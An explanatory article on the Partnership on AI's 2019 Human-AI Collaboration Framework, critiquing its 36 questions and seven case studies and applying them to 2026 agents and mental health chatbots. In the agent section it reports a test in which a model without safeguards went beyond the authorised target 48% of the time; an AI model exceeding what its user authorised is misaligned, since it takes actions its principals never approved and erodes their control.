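# The Partnership on AI's Human-AI Collaboration Framework and its seven case studies (2019)

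## Who made the framework and what it was for

The Human-AI Collaboration Framework is a list of 36 questions for describing how people and an AI system work together in a particular case. The Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit with its staff in San Francisco, published it in September 2019 along with seven case studies. In each case study, a single author describes a technology, such as mental health chatbots or self-driving cars, and then answers the questions about it. The full document, PAI's *Human-AI Collaboration Framework and Case Studies* (2019), has 39 pages, and the questions fill three of them. PAI never defined "human-AI collaboration" and used the term broadly, for anything from asking a voice assistant about the weather to riding in a self-driving car.

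### The Partnership on AI

Large technology companies started PAI. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, wrote on behalf of the AI laboratory DeepMind that it had joined with Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft to form a nonprofit for discussing AI openly and working out best practices on its harder ethical problems. Apple and six board members from the nonprofit world joined in early 2017, according to the Partnership on AI's announcement later that year of 22 more members, including Intel, Sony, Human Rights Watch and UNICEF. The computer scientist Jeffrey Heer (2018), who represented a professional society in PAI, wrote in *The Partnership on AI* that it had over 70 member organisations in nine countries, a mixture of technology companies, universities and nonprofits. By September 2019 PAI had more than 90 members.

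When it joined, Samsung (2018) called PAI "a technology industry consortium". PAI's staff write on the current version of Partnership on AI's *About Us* page that it is neither a trade group nor an advocacy organisation. Both descriptions have some basis. Companies founded PAI and, according to an older version of that page, their membership dues help to fund it, alongside foundation money. Nonprofits and academics sit on the board with the companies.

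### From a theme to an expert group

Collaboration between people and AI was on PAI's agenda from early on. When the research institute Data & Society joined in May 2017, it listed this collaboration among seven "thematic pillars" around which PAI meant to organise its work (Data & Society, 2017). PAI's description of the pillar, on the older Partnership on AI page, is mostly about AI that assists people, such as by helping physicians reach a diagnosis sooner or helping drivers avoid a crash. The page also lists research problems, including how to show people how confident a system is and how a system might work with people to settle uncertainty about what they want. The framework ended up covering much more than assistance, including fully self-driving cars, in which the person is a passenger and no longer drives.

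PAI held its kick-off meeting in Berlin in October 2017. Heer recounted that discussions there and later surveys of members led to three working groups, on safety-critical AI; fairness, transparency and accountability; and labour and the economy. PAI did not form a group on collaboration for another year. Heer sat on the fairness group, which by 2018 was collecting case studies and developing a framework for analysing them. This work was a precedent within PAI for pairing a framework with case studies, although PAI did not mention one when it presented the later project.

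According to Partnership on AI's *Building a Community of Practice* (2018), its group on Collaborations Between People and AI Systems (CPAIS) started on November 15, 2018, the day after the annual meeting of all members in San Francisco. Its aim was to research how AI can serve as a tool that effectively assists people. PAI called it a working group at the time and an "Expert Group" by the following autumn. PAI traces the framework, released ten months after the group started, to the group's first in-person meeting in November 2018, which was presumably the launch itself.

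The group had about 30 members from technology companies, academia and civil society, who worked in policy, research or product development. Its co-chairs were Amber Story of the American Psychological Association and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. Kitano, a robotics researcher who headed Sony Computer Science Laboratories, had been Sony's representative since 2017. Sony was interested in "how to design proper human-AI collaboration", according to the Partnership on AI's page about the company. The American Psychological Association and Samsung were among ten organisations that joined the Partnership in November 2018, the month of the group's first meeting (Partnership on AI, 2018). Samsung announced that it would also join the group. Three of the seven case studies came from these two new members.

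All the members of the group worked on human-AI collaboration in some form, but Partnership on AI reported that they "used disparate heuristics", or rules of thumb, when choosing what the framework should cover and when judging how machines and people ought to work together. PAI gave no examples, but a product manager might judge a chatbot by whether people keep using it, and a policy specialist by who answers for its mistakes. People with such different approaches can misunderstand each other for a long time before they notice that they have different systems in mind, or different features of the same system. A shared list of things to describe is a fairly natural outcome of such a meeting.

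### Why describe before recommending

PAI argued that anyone developing best practices for human-AI collaboration has to decide how to handle transparency and trust, who is responsible for a given decision, and how much a system should do on its own. It reasoned that because the right answers depend on the kind of collaboration, the kinds have to be described first.

The introduction's only example contrasts a person dealing with an AI on a consumer website with one or more people sitting in a self-driving car. PAI observed only that the two call for different features and responses, but the contrast is sound. A poor recommendation on a shopping site wastes a little of the user's time or money, and the user can close the page. A car's mistake can injure people, including pedestrians who never chose to deal with it, and a passenger may have no chance to step in. Suppose a best practice required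 a system to explain each decision and wait for approval before acting. This might be a mild nuisance on the website, but it would be lethal in a car that has to brake for a child.

This is a good argument for describing cases, but it doesn't justify choosing these 36 questions over others, and PAI published no method for turning a set of answers into a recommended practice. One could also object that a few practices apply in nearly every case, so nobody needs a taxonomy before adopting them. Telling people that they are dealing with a machine is plausibly one of these, but the framework includes only a question about whether the person is likely to be aware of it, with no recommendation.

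### Whom PAI wanted to reach

PAI hoped the framework would be a "helpful nudge" towards responsible design of products and tools and towards better policy, and "even" in research on systems that deal with people. Partnership on AI's *PAI Research Promotes Responsible Collaborations between People and AI Systems* (2019), the announcement dated September 25, names researchers, developers and policymakers as people the framework could help, and its closing invitation adds consumers. The same post introduced a companion review of research on trust. Developers are the framework's most obvious audience. Some of its questions, such as how often a system raises false alarms, require knowledge that consumers seldom have.

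PAI wanted its questions to help engineers in particular consider how an AI system affects the people around it, as well as the speed to market and technical performance that development teams already track. A software engineer at what PAI called "a leading technology company" said that thinking through the list of questions would give "a better sense of where I am responsible" for making a tool useful, safe and beneficial to its users. The engineer added that the public could feel more assured knowing that the designer had taken these matters into account.

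The engineer's comment is a single anonymous remark chosen by PAI, which did not say how many people it had asked or what the others thought. The engineer was also predicting what the list would do for future work, and described no product that had changed because of it. The part about the public is weaker, because a designer's answers can reassure people only if they hear about them, and PAI neither asked developers to publish their answers nor arranged for anyone to check them.

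### Questions without an answer key

PAI called the framework's questions "provocations" and did not set out to prescribe "what constitutes appropriate answers". It expected people to disagree, and warned in the introduction that two people might answer differently about the same case, that readers might disagree with the case authors, and that the case authors might hedge or not settle on a single answer. PAI saw this as a benefit because it intended the framework to prompt discussion, whether in one person's head or within a team.

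There is a case for the framework's choice not to give correct answers. One of its topics is agency, meaning how far the person or the system decides and acts for itself. A passenger in a self-driving car may want little agency, but a doctor with little agency over the reading of a scan is a cause for alarm, so no fixed level would be right everywhere. Disagreement over the answers can also be useful. If one designer thinks that users of a voice device have plainly consented, and a colleague asks about the dinner guests whose voices it also picks up, they have found a design problem while it is still easy to fix. The group probably couldn't have agreed on correct answers anyway, since its members judged collaborations by different rules, and PAI's wider membership included both companies that sell AI systems and organisations that campaign against some uses of them.

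No answer to the framework's questions can count as a failure. A developer could write that users do not realise they are dealing with an AI, that errors have serious consequences, and that the system cannot convey how confident it is. That developer would have completed the framework as well as one whose answers were all reassuring. No combination of answers calls for a review or a delay. PAI could have left the answers open and still marked some combinations, such as high stakes with low predictability, for a second look, but it did not. The discussion PAI hoped for also requires a second person, or at least an unusually self-critical engineer, and PAI set out no procedure for comparing one person's answers with another's.

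Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned from PAI in October 2020. It objected that civil society's role in the partnership was shrinking, and it disagreed with PAI's approach to ethics and risk assessment, favouring outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. The complaint was about PAI as a whole, not this framework, but it shows that PAI's members disagreed about whether raising questions for discussion was enough.

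### The seven cases and their authors

PAI gathered case studies to illustrate the questions. Its web page for the framework describes the contributors as AI practitioners "from a range of organizations". The report gives their positions as follows.

| Case study | Author | Position in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistants and users | Claire Leibowicz | Program Lead, PAI |
| Mental health chatbots and users | Yoonsuck Choe | Corporate Vice President, Samsung Research |
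| Intelligent tutoring systems and learners | Amber Story | Associate executive director (scientific affairs), American Psychological Association |
| Assistive computing and motor neuron disease patients | Lama Nachman | Intel Fellow and Director of the Anticipatory Computing Lab, Intel |
| AI drawing tools and artists | Philipp Michel | Project Assistant Professor, University of Tokyo |
| Magnetic resonance imaging and doctors | Bendert Zevenbergen | Visiting Research Fellow, Princeton Center for Information Technology Policy |
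| Autonomous vehicles and passengers | In Kwon Choi | Staff Engineer, Samsung |

Three of the seven authors, Choe, Nachman and Choi, worked for Samsung or Intel, both corporate members of PAI. Leibowicz was on PAI's staff, and Story co-chaired the group. The other two, Michel and Zevenbergen, were at universities. The technologies in the case studies vary much more than the authors' affiliations, and no author came from the rights organisations in PAI's membership, such as the American Civil Liberties Union or Human Rights Watch.

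The "practitioners" also differed in their relation to the technology. Nachman wrote about a communication system that her own team was developing with a user who has ALS, a form of motor neuron disease. Zevenbergen wrote about fastMRI, a project of Facebook and the NYU School of Medicine to speed up MRI scans, and noted that he was not a doctor who used it. An insider like Nachman can say what the designers intend and where the system falls short, but has more of a stake in it than an outsider, who must sometimes guess.

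## The 36 questions and how they are answered

PAI sorted its questions into four parts, covering the collaboration, the situation around it, the AI system and the people. Many of the original questions include examples or lists of options, so this section shortens them.

| Part | Subheading | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the collaboration | Stage of development | 1. Does the system stay fixed after release or keep changing? 2. How much do its developers go on working with it? 3. Do other people use it yet? |
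| | Goals | 4. Are the goals clear? 5. Are they physical, intellectual, emotional or motivational? 6. Does the interaction depend on empathy? 7. Do the person's goals match the system's? |
| | Interaction pattern | 8. Does it happen once or repeatedly, and how often? 9. Do both sides act at once or take turns? |
| | Degree of agency | 10. Which side contributes more to decisions, and to actions? 11. How much agency does each side have? |
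| Nature of the situation | Location and context | 12. Are other people or AI systems involved as third parties? 13. Do the two sides meet physically or virtually? |
| | Awareness | 14. Does the person probably know that this is an AI? 15. Does the person need to consent? |
| | Consequences | 16. How serious would a failure be? 17. How large are the benefits if it works? 18. What good or harm could the outcome bring? 19. What are the broader impacts? 20. How much do users consider privacy and security? |
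| | Assessment | 21. Who judges the collaboration? 22. Is the judgement subjective or objective? |
| | Level of trust | 23. Are both sides trusting and trustworthy? |
| AI system | Interactivity | 24. Does it work through a screen, voice, a wearable, virtual reality or something else? 25. Could the kind of data affect how it interacts? |
| | Adaptability | 26. Does it passively provide information or anticipate the next step? |
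| | Performance | 27. How predictable is it? 28. Does it often produce false positives or false negatives? |
| | Explainability | 29. Can it convey how confident it is? 30. How does it convey the way it reached a decision? |
| | Personification | 31. How human-like is it? 32. How easily do people treat it as human? |
| People | Age | 33. Are they children, adults or over 65? |
| | Differently-abled | 34. Do they have special needs? |
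| | Culture | 35. Do they have cultural norms in common? 36. How much experience of technology do they have? |

### Why the answers matter to a designer

PAI printed the questions without saying why it chose each one, so readers have to work out for themselves what an answer would change. In the part on the collaboration, whether the system stays fixed matters because developers can test a fixed system once, before release, while a system that keeps changing can later fail a test it passed. The questions about goals affect what counts as success. For example, a chatbot for comforting people can give accurate answers and still fail. When a person and a system take turns, the person has a moment to check what the system has done. A car that steers while its passenger reads doesn't provide that moment, so its designer has to add one, perhaps with a warning or a stop button. The questions on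 agency affect which steps should wait for a person's approval.

Twelve of the questions are about the situation, more than about any other part. Someone who never chose to use a system may still need to know about it, as with Nachman's communication aid, which would record whoever is talking to its user. The answers on failure and benefit should affect how much testing a system gets. The privacy question is odd because PAI asked how much users think about privacy, not how much they have. Michel answered "low" for a drawing program, and Leibowicz answered "low" for voice assistants because people who worry about privacy would be reluctant to use one. A designer can reasonably accept low concern about drawings, but low concern about a microphone in the kitchen is a reason for more protection, since its users aren't looking out for themselves.

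Among the nine questions about the AI system, the one on confidence is useful because a doctor can look harder at a scan if the system signals that it is unsure. The two questions on personification are distinct. Choe recalled ELIZA, a simple pattern-matching chatbot from decades ago that naive users thought almost human. Even a system that crude may need to remind users that it is a program. The question about data and interactivity is less useful because PAI wanted characteristics that distinguish collaborations, and all seven case authors answered "yes" or "probably". Zevenbergen added that he wasn't sure he could say how.

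Only four of the 36 questions are about the people involved. The "under 18" age bracket groups five-year-olds with teenagers learning to drive. PAI asked about experience with technology but not about knowledge of the task, which often allows a person to catch a mistake. A radiologist and a patient might be equally used to computers, but only the radiologist is likely to notice that a scan looks wrong.

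### Ratings, categories and open answers

Eight questions have a rating scale. The scales for severity of failure, size of the benefits, concern for privacy, predictability, and experience with technology run from low to high. The scale for the developers' continuing work runs from "no collaboration" to "active collaboration", the one for human-likeness from "not very" to "highly", and the one for agency over five steps from "none" to "full". By a rough count, eleven more questions offer categories, twelve are yes-or-no questions, and five are open. The count is rough because a "yes" alone to some of the yes-or-no questions, such as whether users have cultural norms, would give a designer almost no information.

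PAI did not define the points on the scales. Michel rated his drawing tool moderately predictable, and Choi gave self-driving cars the same rating, though presumably nobody would accept as much unpredictability from a car as from a drawing tool.

The framework doesn't weight the questions or combine the answers into a total score. A total would make little sense, because on several of the scales neither end is better for every system. High predictability, for example, is desirable in a car but would make an AI drawing partner dull.

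### The drawing tool as a worked example

Michel's answers are short, which makes his case the easiest to follow. He wrote about Sketch-RNN, a neural network that continues a user's sketch, and Magic Sketchpad, a game that uses it. The user picks one of about 120 kinds of object and starts to draw. The network then tries to complete the sketch, and the user can take over again.

*A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings* (Ha and Eck, 2017) explains how the network does this. The network treats a drawing as a list of pen movements instead of a grid of pixels. Each entry records how far the pen has moved and whether it stays on the paper, lifts off or stops for good. Ha and Eck trained the network on sketches from Quick, Draw!, an online game in which players have less than 20 seconds to draw a given object. From the strokes so far, the network calculates probabilities for the next movement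 and picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. It repeats this until it picks "stop" or the sketch reaches a maximum length.

According to Michel's answers on the collaboration, the system stays fixed once deployed, though its developers still do a moderate amount of work with it, and people outside the team use it. The goals are clear, "motivational and emotional", and the same for both sides. The collaboration does not require empathy. Sessions last minutes, and the user chooses when to have another. The two sides take turns, either may contribute more, and both have limited agency.

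On the situation, he answered that no third parties are involved and that the user and the AI interact virtually. Users know they are dealing with an AI, and their consent is not required. Failure would matter little, and success would bring modest benefits (creativity, entertainment, perhaps better artistic skills). Users think little about privacy and judge the results subjectively. He described both sides as trusting and trustworthy.

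The system works through a screen, is mostly passive and is moderately predictable. It cannot convey its confidence, and it shows its decisions only by drawing them. It is not human-like or easily mistaken for a human. Its users can be any age. They have moderate experience with technology, no special needs and no shared cultural norms. Michel wrote "N/A as it is art" about false positives and false negatives.

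This profile could guide the tool's design. A bad stroke does almost no harm and the user sees it at once, so the tool needs no confidence display or approval step. The designer should focus on speed, an easy way to undo, and surprise, since Michel found the collaboration most interesting when the network took a sketch in an unplanned direction. Because the network doesn't change after release, the designer can also do most of the testing beforehand.

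The profile doesn't specify how predictable the system should be. In Sketch-RNN, predictability is controlled by a setting that Ha and Eck call the temperature, which they usually set between 0 and 1. Close to 0, the network always draws the most likely next movement, and higher values make it more random. They used 0.8 to complete unfinished sketches. The answer "moderately predictable" therefore reflects a choice of setting that could have been different.

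The answer "N/A as it is art" is half right. A false positive reports something that isn't there, and a false negative misses something that is. A network that only draws does neither, but it makes other kinds of mistakes. Magenta, the Google project that put the tool online, warns that the tool's endings can be "hideous and totally wrong". PAI could have asked what kinds of error a system makes and how often, which would suit a drawing tool as well as a scanner.

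An experiment from three months before the framework gives firmer answers than Michel's to two of the questions. In *collabdraw*, Fan, Dinculescu and Ha (2019) had 90 people draw eight kinds of animal, sometimes alone and sometimes alternating strokes with the neural network Sketch-RNN. An image classifier then estimated which of the eight animals each sketch showed. The average probability it gave the correct animal was 0.357 for joint sketches and 0.333 for solo ones, compared with 0.125 for a random guess. The difference between joint and solo sketches was not statistically significant. Erasing the network's strokes from the joint sketches lowered the figure to 0.277, and erasing the person's strokes instead lowered it to 0.269, so by this measure the person and the network contributed about equally.

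Michel had written that either side might contribute more and that assessment was subjective. Both answers are still defensible, because the participants were told to draw a particular animal, whereas an artist may have no set subject, and a recognisable pig isn't necessarily an interesting one. But the experiment shows that a joint drawing can be measured objectively, and the framework gives nobody a reason to look for such a measure.

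### Questions with faulty wording

Question 7, on whether the person's goals match the system's, assumes that an AI system has goals. Story, writing about tutoring systems, answered: "I'm not sure what the AI's goals would be." Ha and Eck trained Sketch-RNN to give high probability to the strokes that people had drawn, which is the nearest thing it has to a goal. This training makes it favour typical drawings. When they gave a network trained on cats a cat's face with three eyes, it redrew the face with two. Magenta even suggests deliberately drawing against the network's predictions, to "not conform to the masses". Michel's "yes" is reasonable if the user wants a quick, ordinary cat, but wrong if they want the third eye. A company's goals can also differ from the user's, for instance if it hopes that a voice assistant will sell things. It would have been clearer to ask what the developers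 built the system to do, and how that might differ from what the user wants.

Question 23 combines four questions about trust: whether the person trusts the system, whether the system trusts the person, and whether each deserves trust. Michel answered all four with one "yes", though it is unclear what it would mean for a drawing network to trust anyone. Story answered them separately, and the answers differed because a student may well trust a tutoring system and also try to trick it.

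Question 18, on the good or harm that the outcome could bring, repeats much of questions 16 and 17, on failure and benefit. It could usefully cover systems that work exactly as their designers intended and still do harm, which the other two questions would miss. But the wording doesn't show that PAI had this in mind. Leibowicz used question 18 to discuss Apple's assistant Siri failing to find abortion clinics, which belongs under the question on failure.

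The lack of a definition of "agency" is a bigger problem, because agency has its own subheading and the longest scale. Leibowicz gave the user of a voice assistant full agency because the user can switch it off. Choe also gave the user of a mental health chatbot full agency, and then asked, "but isn't this always the case?" By Leibowicz's standard, Michel's artist has full agency too, since anyone can close a drawing program, but Michel rated the artist's agency as limited. He may have meant that each side controls only its own strokes. Both readings are sensible, but ratings based on different readings can't be compared.

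### What PAI did not ask

Partnership on AI wrote that best practices "must address" a set of issues, and the framework has questions on most of them. The questions on confidence and explanation cover transparency, question 23 covers trust, and the questions on agency cover autonomy. No question covers responsibility for specific decisions. Question 21, on who judges the collaboration, comes closest, but the person who notices an error may not be the one responsible for it. If an AI-reconstructed scan hides a tumour, the blame might fall on the doctor, the hospital or the developer, and a team could answer all 36 questions without discussing which.

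PAI also did not ask about bias in training data, although such bias is relevant to the drawing tool. *Exploring and Visualizing an Open Global Dataset* (Jana and Lovejoy, 2017) examines the Quick, Draw! sketches, the source of Sketch-RNN's training data, and reports that the players came overwhelmingly from the United States and Europe. Among more than 115,000 drawings of shoes, one style resembling a sneaker was so common that a network learned to recognise only that style as a shoe. People in different regions also drew chairs from different angles and put mug handles on different sides.

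*Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (Pera, Martino and colleagues, 2026) later supported this with an analysis of a much larger set of 2.6 billion sketches from the game, 41.3% of them from the United States. When countries were grouped by how similarly people drew, they formed clear regional clusters, such as South America and the English-speaking countries. Michel's "no" on cultural norms may only have meant that the tool's users share no single culture, which is true. Asking whose drawings the network had learned from would have revealed the problem.

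The framework also does not cover how an affected person can complain. Question 12 prompts a developer to notice third parties, such as pedestrians around a self-driving car, but PAI did not then ask what those people can do if the system harms them.

In its introduction, PAI claimed only to identify "some characteristics" of collaborations, which is a fair answer to anyone who expected a complete list. The list is already long, and teams can add to it. Bias or complaints might come up under "broader impacts", but mainly if the person answering has already thought of them, and a list of prompts is most useful to people who haven't. PAI's answer is weakest as a defence for omitting responsibility, which PAI itself had named and could have covered in place of question 18.

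### An illustration with an AI agent from 2026

In the seven cases, the people deal with one AI system at a time. By 2026 AI companies were selling agents that work for long periods and direct other agents. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a "lead agent" that, in the company's tests, ran loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinated hundreds of "subagents", sometimes more than a thousand. Suppose someone asks this agent to repair a large program and then goes home for the night. The answers below to four of PAI's questions are illustrative and don't come from PAI or the companies.

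**Matching goals (question 7).** This question fits better than it did in 2019. Users now set explicit goals, and Anthropic's training session *Working with Autonomous Agents* covers how to give the agent goals and "ways to verify them". An agent can still exceed what its user authorised, and a measured rate of how often this happens is more informative than a "yes" answer. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports a test in which models faced difficult or impossible tasks. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

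**Acting at the same time or taking turns (question 9).** Each option fits only part of the night's work. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide to the previous version, recommends letting the lead agent keep working while its subagents run, so the AI systems act at the same time. The user is asleep, neither working alongside them nor taking a turn. PAI's two options leave out delegation, in which a person hands over a job and checks it later.

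**Agency (question 11).** The scale's wording still works, but each side now needs more than one rating. According to OpenAI, Astra can ask the user a question and carry on with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits when the decision is consequential. Its agency is therefore high for routine choices and limited for important ones within the same job. Agency also varies with the user. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual steps and interrupt more often. The person who has gone home has full agency in Leibowicz's sense because they could stop the agent at any time, but that ability is of little use while they are asleep.

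Question 12, on third parties, has no clear yes or no answer for the subagents. PAI explained that students in a class with an AI teacher are not third parties, because they take part in the interaction. The subagents take part too, so by that reasoning the answer is "no". But the user never deals with them and may not know how many there are, which makes them look like the "other AI systems" in PAI's wording, so the answer would be "yes". A designer would learn more by asking which agent directs each subagent and what each subagent can change. Either way, the colleagues who rely on the program are third parties, and they may find it changed in the morning.

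## What the seven case studies show

The table below shortens the seven authors' answers to five of the Partnership on AI's questions but keeps their hedges. One cell is blank because Zevenbergen did not rate the AI system's agency.

| Case | Person's agency (11) | AI's agency (11) | Consequences of failure (16) | Users' concern for privacy (20) | Predictability (27) | Who judges the results (21) |
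|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistants | Full | Moderate | Moderate, depending on the situation | Low | Moderate | User |
| Mental health chatbots | Full, "but isn't this always the case?" | Unknown, "as it depends" | Moderate or high, depending on what the user expected | High | Moderate | Psychotherapist |
| Tutoring systems | High | Anything from none to high | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Usually predictable | Student, teacher, parent |
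| Assistive speech | "Hard to tell": full, but typing takes a long time | Moderate | Moderate | "Currently low" | Moderate | User |
| Drawing tools | Limited | Limited | Low | Low | Moderate | User |
| MRI | Full, "arguable, though" | | Potentially high | Likely high | Probably low | Researchers and doctors |
| Self-driving cars | Moderate | High | High | Low | Moderate | Vehicle companies, transit agencies |

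Virtual assistants such as Alexa and Siri answer spoken requests, set reminders and control lights or heating. Mental health chatbots aim to improve the user's state of mind through conversation. Choe's example was Woebot, which used techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts. A tutoring system estimates what a student knows, picks the next exercise accordingly, and updates the estimate after each answer. Nachman's system speaks for people who are losing their speech to motor neuron disease. In the MRI case, a neural network builds an image from a fraction of the usual scanner data, so the patient spends less time in the machine. Choi's case covers passengers in cars with varying degrees of automation, and Michel's covers the drawing tool Sketch-RNN.

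Five questions are enough to tell the cases apart, since no two rows are the same. Predictability helps little, because five of the seven authors chose "moderate". The column on who judges the results is more useful. In three cases, the user does. For self-driving cars, Choi named the companies and transit agencies, but not the passengers or pedestrians.

### What the questions added to the assistive-speech case

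Nachman's case is the best evidence that answering the questions can reveal something a description misses. People with motor neuron disease gradually lose control of their muscles. Many communicate by typing with an eye tracker, and a synthetic voice reads the text aloud. Word prediction makes this much faster. Stephen Hawking, who worked with Nachman's team on an earlier system, had to type less than 10% of the characters. Even so, the other person may wait a long time for a reply while the user concentrates on the text instead of on them.

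Nachman proposed a system that recognises what the other person in a conversation is saying and suggests whole replies. The user could pick one, guide the system towards a better one, or type a reply from scratch. The system would also draw on its memory of earlier conversations with the same person. A user who picked a reply only because it was quick could flag it as a poor fit, and the system would ask about it later.

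This description is written almost entirely from the user's side. It presents the other speaker as someone who has to wait and whose words the system needs. Nachman considered that speaker's own interests in her answers to three questions. On third parties (question 12), she noted that the system will analyse the other speaker's words. On awareness (question 14), she wrote that the user clearly knows an AI is involved, but that others might assume the device is only typing the user's thoughts. On consent (question 15), she concluded that because the system will record these people, they should know about it and agree.

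Someone who read only the description could build the system without including a way to tell visitors about the microphone. Someone who also read the answers would be unlikely to miss that, and would see further design problems. The user, for whom every sentence is an effort, can't be expected to explain the system to each visitor, so the device should probably do it, perhaps with a light or a spoken notice. Visitors who believe the user composed every word may also read too much into a phrase the user picked because it was the closest available.

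None of this proves that the questions changed the system. Nachman was already developing it, and may have thought about consent long before but left it out of a short description of the technology.

Her answer on agency is also the most careful of the seven. The user has full agency in one sense, because they can always reject the suggestions and type what they want, but typing takes so long that they have less in practice. Leibowicz's test for full agency, whether the user can switch the system off, would be absurdly reassuring here, because the user can speak only through the device.

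The questions on awareness and consent revealed much less in other cases, because the authors applied them to fewer people. Choi listed pedestrians as possible third parties but answered "yes" to both questions, evidently with the passenger in mind, since pedestrians have not consented. Zevenbergen listed patients as third parties but considered only whether doctors know that they are using AI, and wrote "unsure" on consent. He did not discuss whether patients should be told that software filled in part of the scan. PAI's wording partly explains these gaps, since both questions refer to "the human". Asking them again about each third party would have led every author to consider those people, as Nachman did without being asked.

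### How the authors read the same question differently

Zevenbergen rated the MRI system's predictability "probably low, otherwise there would be no need to do MRI scans". He was describing how uncertain the doctor is about the patient's body. A thermometer is useful because nobody knows the patient's temperature in advance, but a good thermometer is still very predictable. A hospital needs to know whether the network turns similar scanner data into similarly accurate images, and his answer does not address that.

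Two other authors understood predictability differently. Story called tutoring systems "high performing, predictable", treating predictability as a kind of reliability. Choe considered whether the user would stay interested, and warned that a chatbot could be too predictable as well as too unpredictable. Choe's copy of the questionnaire adds the words "to the user" to the question. The "moderate" in the chatbot row and the "probably low" in the MRI row therefore measure different things, and comparing them does not show which system behaves more consistently.

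The authors also disagreed on the question about matching goals. Story did not know what the AI's goals would be. Five others answered "yes", and Choi answered "yes, if safety is ensured", adding that this was a large contingency. Zevenbergen's "yes" most needs checking. He gave the shared goal as "detecting anomalies in bodies", but by his own account the network's job is to produce an image of similar quality to a normal scan. Those goals can differ, because an image could match a normal scan almost everywhere and still lose a small lesion. That would be a minor error in image quality but a serious one for the doctor. Zevenbergen raised this risk in his description, and answering "no" here would have connected it to the design.

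### Answers that conflict with the descriptions

Choi answered "No" to whether self-driving cars often produce false positives or false negatives. Three pages earlier, the same case reports several deaths of drivers using Tesla's Autopilot and the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test vehicle, all between 2016 and 2018. Both statements could be true, because a car makes an enormous number of judgements on every trip and could get nearly all of them right and still kill someone. But if that is what Choi meant, the answer leaves out the errors that matter most, and "often" is the wrong test for a system whose failures Choi rated as highly consequential.

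Choe rated mental health chatbots "highly human-like" in their dialogue, although, according to the case description, reviewers often call their responses artificial or scripted. Choe also answered that these conversations are in most cases strictly private, but then named a psychotherapist as the main judge of the results. It is hard to see how a therapist could judge the results without being present.

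In the MRI case, Zevenbergen described the doctor and the system as working concurrently, but explained in the next sentence that the system probably has to finish before the doctor can interpret anything, which would mean they take turns. The mistake is small but matters in practice, because a doctor who receives a finished image has a natural moment to check it.

A second person reading each case would probably have caught most of these conflicts. PAI published the answers without resolving them, which is honest but makes the completed questionnaires unreliable as reference descriptions of the technologies.

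### How much of this is guesswork

Partnership on AI called the seven contributors practitioners, but only Nachman described building the system in her case. Leibowicz wrote, "Disclaimer, I do not use a virtual assistant", when rating how much virtual assistants benefit their users. By a rough count, Zevenbergen signalled guesswork in 17 of his 36 answers, with words such as "likely", "unsure" or "I would hope". Story did so in nine, writing "I imagine that this varies" about errors and "I don't think it does" about whether a tutoring system explains its decisions.

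Story's answers are vague partly because she wrote about tutoring systems in general, and the answers often vary from one system to another. Her case names three products (ALEKS, Cognitive Tutor and AutoTutor), and answers about any one of them would have been firmer.

A guess can still be useful if it is labeled as one. Zevenbergen was unsure whether the MRI system could convey its confidence, "but it should". This gives developers a requirement to meet and hospitals a question to ask before buying. Guesses that read like facts are less helpful. Asked about confidence, Story instead wrote that she would not think a tutoring system needed to explain its feedback. But a tutoring system only estimates what a student knows, and a teacher would want to know if it had concluded from little evidence that a child had mastered fractions.

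### Mental health chatbots since 2019

Woebot, the app Choe used as an example, is no longer available. Woebot Health announced in April 2025 that it would retire the app on June 30, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). The company had raised $90 million in a single funding round four years earlier. Its founder, Alison Darcy, said that AI was moving faster than the US Food and Drug Administration could regulate it, according to STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025). Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, also point to regulatory uncertainty, along with a growing preference for generative systems. Woebot appears to have relied on scripted conversation until it closed, rather than composing a new reply each time as generative chatbots do.

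This change affects several of Choe's answers. "Highly human-like" fits much better now. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which therapists tried to tell human therapists' transcripts from chatbots' and were right 53.9% of the time, no better than guessing. "Moderate" predictability is now too broad, because it covers both scripted chatbots, which can only give replies that somebody wrote in advance, and generative ones, which can produce replies that nobody has checked.

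Choe expected high benefits, including "greatly improved mental health". *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025), the best-known trial of a generative chatbot, gives this some support. It tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half could use Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Symptoms fell significantly more among the Therabot users. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives average reductions of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders.

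A trial that compares therapy with a waiting list can't separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of attention and hope, because people on the list know they are getting nothing. Staff also monitored Therabot, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and correcting 13 inappropriate responses, some of which gave medical advice. Golden and Aboujaoude write that clinicians reviewed every message before participants saw it, which is hard to reconcile with the need for corrections. Either way, the trial does not show how Therabot would perform without staff oversight.

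Other results are more modest:

| Study | What it tested | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuta and colleagues | A therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or nothing, for three weeks (147 adults) | Both chatbots lowered one of two depression scores | No significant change |
| Cachia and colleagues | A generative well-being app for six weeks (486 students) | No significant change | No significant change |
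| Yuan and colleagues | Ten earlier trials of chatbots using cognitive behavioural therapy (1,301 people) | Moderate improvement | No significant change |

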